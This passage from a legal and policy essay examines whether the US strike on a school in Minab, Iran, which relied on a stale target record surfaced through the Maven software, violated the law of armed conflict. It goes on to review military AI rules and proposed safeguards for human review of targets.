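If commanders did approve the Minab strike despite warnings about old records, whether they broke the law depends on what it required them to do about those warnings. The law of armed conflict requires quite a lot. Military orders on AI add relatively little, because most of them concern weapons that fire without a person's approval, and people approved this strike.

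### The duty to verify

The central rules are in Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but is bound by these rules because it accepts them as customary law (Kumar, 2026, *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*). People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and take all feasible precautions when they choose weapons and methods. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

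A faint doubt does not trigger the duty to cancel an attack. But doubt matters before approval, because Article 52 requires attackers to presume that a school or a house is civilian if they are unsure how it is being used. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual has included a similar presumption since 2023. An officer who notices bright murals on a supposed barracks should therefore find out more before approving a strike. If children appear in the yard after the approval, the officer has to stop the attack.

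Neither rule deals with a stale record by itself. An entry that reads "naval barracks" leaves the officer in no doubt, so the presumption doesn't apply. The mistake can't become apparent until somebody checks the record, and only the duty to verify requires that.

How much checking the rule requires depends on the meaning of "feasible". When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it defined the word as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the standard varies with the time and resources available but always requires reasonably current data. Under American doctrine, targeting officers should also consult all sources rather than simply accept a label from a database. If that label is out of date, a military lawyer who is given it when reviewing the target will approve the same mistake.

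### Whether software makes more checking feasible

Software should raise the standard for checking targets, because an army that owns software able to compare a target record with public maps in a second can hardly argue that it had no time to do so. On the usual reading, the law doesn't oblige every army to buy such tools, so more checking may be feasible for the United States than for a poorer opponent.

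A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, argues that an army using AI in targeting must also take precautions to ensure that the AI is accurate and reliable. This seems right, since officers who don't know what a tool checks can't verify much with it. At Minab, this duty would have included finding out whether Maven checked the age of a record. But a targeting officer can't test Maven during a shift, so most of this duty has to fall on the people who bought the system and put it into use.

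Software can also leave people less time to check, as in the earlier example of 20 reviewers with 5,000 proposals a day. A reviewer may well do everything feasible in the 2.9 minutes available for each proposal. But Kumar cites commentators who point out that a measure beyond a junior officer's authority may be feasible for a very senior one, so the duty to gather information in advance can extend to the most senior commanders. On this view, lack of time excuses the reviewer more readily than the commander who assigned the workload.

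Article 57 does not mention attackers who choose to act in haste. A commander can fairly plead lack of time when the enemy forces a quick decision, as when a launcher is about to fire. Military reasons for a fast opening assault also count, because hitting many sites at once can stop the enemy from moving its missiles. But that justifies striking the targets at the same time, and staff could have checked the records weeks earlier. Pleading lack of time therefore looks weak for Minab, where the target was a building and the United States chose the date.

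### Was the Minab strike lawful?

Most published assessments conclude that the United States probably broke the law by failing to verify the target. More than 100 US-based international law experts, including the former State Department legal adviser Harold Koh, said in April that the strike likely violated the law. *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, from the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, refers to serious violations of the duty to take precautions. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound, which makes a stray missile unlikely. The lawyers mostly relied on the same news reports about the Pentagon's preliminary findings, so their agreement is better evidence about the law than about the facts.

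The best defence is that the attack was an honest mistake. Just Security explains that the United States considers an attack lawful if the attacker reasonably believed in good faith that the target was military. The Law of War Manual adds that accidents and poor military judgement do not by themselves breach the duty to take precautions. Human Rights Watch (2026), where Kumar works, replies that this was no "blameless mistake". The disagreement is mainly about whether the belief was reasonable. An officer who wrongly thought that Maven flagged stale records might have acted reasonably if nobody had explained that it didn't, but the organisation that failed to explain this is harder to defend.

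Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, points out that Iran also had duties. Article 58 requires states to protect their own civilians from the effects of attacks, so Iran should not have put a school beside a military compound. This criticism is fair, but as Boothby also stresses, it doesn't release the attacker from the duty to verify. The school's location also explains little about this strike, because the missiles hit the building they were aimed at.

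Whether the strike was a war crime is more disputed. Just Security applies the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, which generally requires intent and knowledge. It concludes that an error from an old database falls well short of that standard if nobody involved knew the building was a school. Kumar instead cites the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held in 2003 that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The American military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately, so the same act could be a war crime before one court but not another.

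The UN mission took the broader view. AP reported that it found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would need. *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ynetnews, quotes the mission's reasoning that the United States had acted recklessly while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

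That awareness is the hardest part to prove. CNN's report that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence is probably the best public evidence for it, but a general warning doesn't make clear what a commander knew. In the earlier invented example, ten of the 600 buildings with a warning had passed into civilian use. The risk for any one building was under 2%, which a court might not call substantial, but a commander who struck all 600 should have expected about ten mistakes. Courts usually judge one attack at a time, which works better for a single airstrike than for a list of a thousand targets. Before CNN's report, Just Security wrote that commanders were unlikely to be liable for their subordinates' errors without evidence that somebody had specifically warned them about this misclassification.

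It is also unclear what intelligence the United States relied on. According to Reuters' summary of the mission's report, it acted on poorly verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, but the American officials who spoke to reporters described an old building record. Both could be true if somebody thought the commander was in one of the base's buildings. That would make the haste easier to understand, because a person can leave at any moment, but staff could still have checked beforehand what each building was.

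The mission's conclusion drew criticism even from lawyers open to it. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case, and Opinio Juris published a more hostile critique. One difficulty is the word "indiscriminate", which usually describes an attack that isn't directed at a specific military target, such as shelling a whole town, whereas the mission found that the school was the intended point of impact. One possible answer is that an attacker who hasn't checked what a building is can't properly direct an attack at a military objective.

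The later missiles raise a separate issue under the duty to cancel. Just Security reports three strikes on the compound and raises the question of whether anybody looked at the result of the first before releasing the others. If the missiles were pre-programmed and close together, there may have been nothing to reassess. If somebody could see children outside and could still divert a missile, failing to do so would be a further breach.

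Just Security suggests punishing those responsible for dereliction of duty, an ordinary military offence. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it, but not that anybody meant to hit a school. This looks like the most realistic charge, but it covers only people in uniform, which excludes civilian analysts, and it is easier to prove against the person who failed to update a file than against the general who set the pace. The precedents don't suggest severe punishment for anyone. After American aircraft hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military accepted that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but said this was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Kumar describes the discipline that followed as minimal.

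States also have a duty to investigate credible allegations like these. The UN mission called for independent investigations and full compensation for the victims, according to Global Issues. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to hold back its findings until after the midterm elections.

### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

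Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, is the Pentagon's best-known order on human control of weapons. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". American diplomats explained at UN talks in 2018 that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and the functions of a single weapon. A person doesn't have to approve every shot either. A captain who decides when and where to switch on a ship's automatic defences has already exercised judgement.

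How far the directive applies to Maven depends on how it defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It defines autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find possible targets, point them out and rank them. Unlike semi-autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, with exceptions such as defending a base against a sudden missile attack.

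If Maven counts as part of a weapon at all, it is therefore part of a semi-autonomous one. Some general duties would apply, including realistic testing and displays that trained operators can readily understand. But the directive sets no minimum time for the operator's decision and does not require a second source. Under its terms, an officer who clicks "accept" after two seconds has selected the target just as much as one who compares three sources for an hour. A headquarters could cut its reviews from 14 minutes to 20 seconds without needing approval under the directive.

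The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, a memorandum from Defense Secretary Hegseth, emphasises speed. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI, and announced a project to develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. A memorandum can't change the law of war, so the duty to verify still applies. But officers who read it can infer that their superiors would rather forgive mistakes made through haste than through delay. Kumar adds that Hegseth has replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, which may make other military lawyers more reluctant to object.

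### Britain, the 2023 declaration and the UN talks

Britain's policy covers more, because the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) applies to military AI in general, including tools for intelligence and planning. It rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A 2024 directive, *JSP 936*, requires the main defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI ethics, and requires more senior people to approve riskier projects. British officials would therefore have to assess the risks of a targeting assistant even if a person fires every weapon. But "context-appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as "appropriate", and Britain's targeting programme could adopt the principle "automation by default, human by exception" under the same policy.

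More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. They agree that people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration explicitly covers decision-support systems, but it isn't binding, and there is little evidence that training works. At Minab, training could have corrected a false belief about what Maven checked, but it probably wouldn't have stopped commanders who had seen a warning and decided to go ahead.

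Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. A group of government experts has been working on a draft text and was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. Agreement is difficult because the group works by consensus. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on these weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, and five voted against it, including the United States and Russia. The Geneva draft concerns autonomous weapons, so even a strict treaty based on it would not cover most of what Maven does.

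| Rule | Does it apply when software recommends and a person fires? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify (Article 57) | Yes | Yes, by treaty or custom |
| Directive 3000.09 | At most its general duties | On the Pentagon |
| British AI policy | Yes | On British defence staff |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Yes | No |
| UN draft on autonomous weapons | No | No |

### Congress and a supplier's terms

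Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, which the Minab strike had. If the witnesses at the congressional hearing of 16 September 2026, which Oliverio covered, are right to doubt that human approval is enough, a law that only requires approval will not solve the problem.

*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, urges Congress to put safeguards in the defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027. That may be the most practical route, because Congress passes such a bill every year. Political support has been one-sided. The more than 120 members who asked the Pentagon whether it would investigate Minab as a possible war crime were all Democrats, who then controlled neither house.

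Anthropic tried to exclude two uses of Claude through its contract, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. The dispute ended with the order to stop using Claude. Neither limit would have prevented the Minab strike, because people approved the target. A supplier also can't easily see what a customer does on a secret network, and the customer can buy from somebody else.

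### Safeguards and the military objections to them

More specific rules could set out what the person who approves has to do. If intelligence had an expiry date, staff could not use an old record to justify striking a building until somebody had examined a newer picture. Kumar argues that any reasonable commander would require fresh satellite images at regular intervals. Officers could object that a war may start when half the records have lapsed, or that cloud may hide the site for days. But the routine work seems manageable. Checking 10,000 records once a year, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,670 hours, roughly one person's working year. The rule could let a named commander override it for urgent targets.

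A bigger problem would be staff renewing expiry dates without learning anything new. At Minab, staff reportedly reviewed the building several times and left the entry unchanged. The expiry date should therefore depend on the date of the latest picture rather than the date of the last review. Renewal should also require a written statement of what the building is used for now.

A *second reviewer who has not seen the machine's answer* could look at the evidence and say what the target appears to be. Somebody who saw a recent picture of the Minab site without the label "naval base" would very likely have recognised a school. The military objection is that this takes more people and produces false alarms, since a secret headquarters may look like an ordinary house. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and the reviewer disputes 15 of those and 98 of the 980 correct ones. Staff would have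 113 disputes to settle, which at half an hour each would take about 57 hours, or five people on a 12-hour shift.

That delay is reasonable for planned strikes on buildings but far too long for a moving launcher. Staff could reduce the false alarms by giving the reviewer the original intercepts and witness reports as well as the picture, while hiding the software's score and recommendation. The benefit would be smaller if both reviewers received the same outdated picture.

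Militaries could limit delegation by type of target. The rule described earlier, that strikes on apartment blocks need approval from above, could also cover former military buildings. Officers could object that the enemy will learn the rule and move into apartment blocks, and that a unit with a jammed radio may lose the chance to strike. An exception for troops under fire would deal with the most urgent cases, though a few legitimate targets would still escape. But the rule would protect the places where a small unit is most likely to need a lawyer or a second analyst. It would not have helped at Minab, where a senior command was already making the decision.

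*Logs of refusals* would record how many proposals each headquarters received, how many it refused and why. A low number of refusals needs careful interpretation. If 2% of proposals are wrong and reviewers catch three-quarters of them, they would refuse about 1.5% of all proposals. By chance, they would then approve 100 in a row about one time in five, but 500 in a row only about one time in 2,000. A headquarters that had approved 500 in a row would therefore warrant a visit, unless its software was unusually accurate.

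Officers might respond to such logs by rejecting a few good targets for show. They could also fear that a prosecutor would use the logs as evidence of dereliction. An enemy who obtained the logs could learn what the army hesitates to strike. Planted errors, as in the exercises proposed earlier, would make rejections for show less useful, because inspectors could see whether reviewers had rejected the right proposals. An office outside the chain of command could keep the detailed logs secret and give Congress only the totals for each headquarters. Prosecutors would probably still want access after a strike like Minab, so officers would still have some reason to fear the logs.
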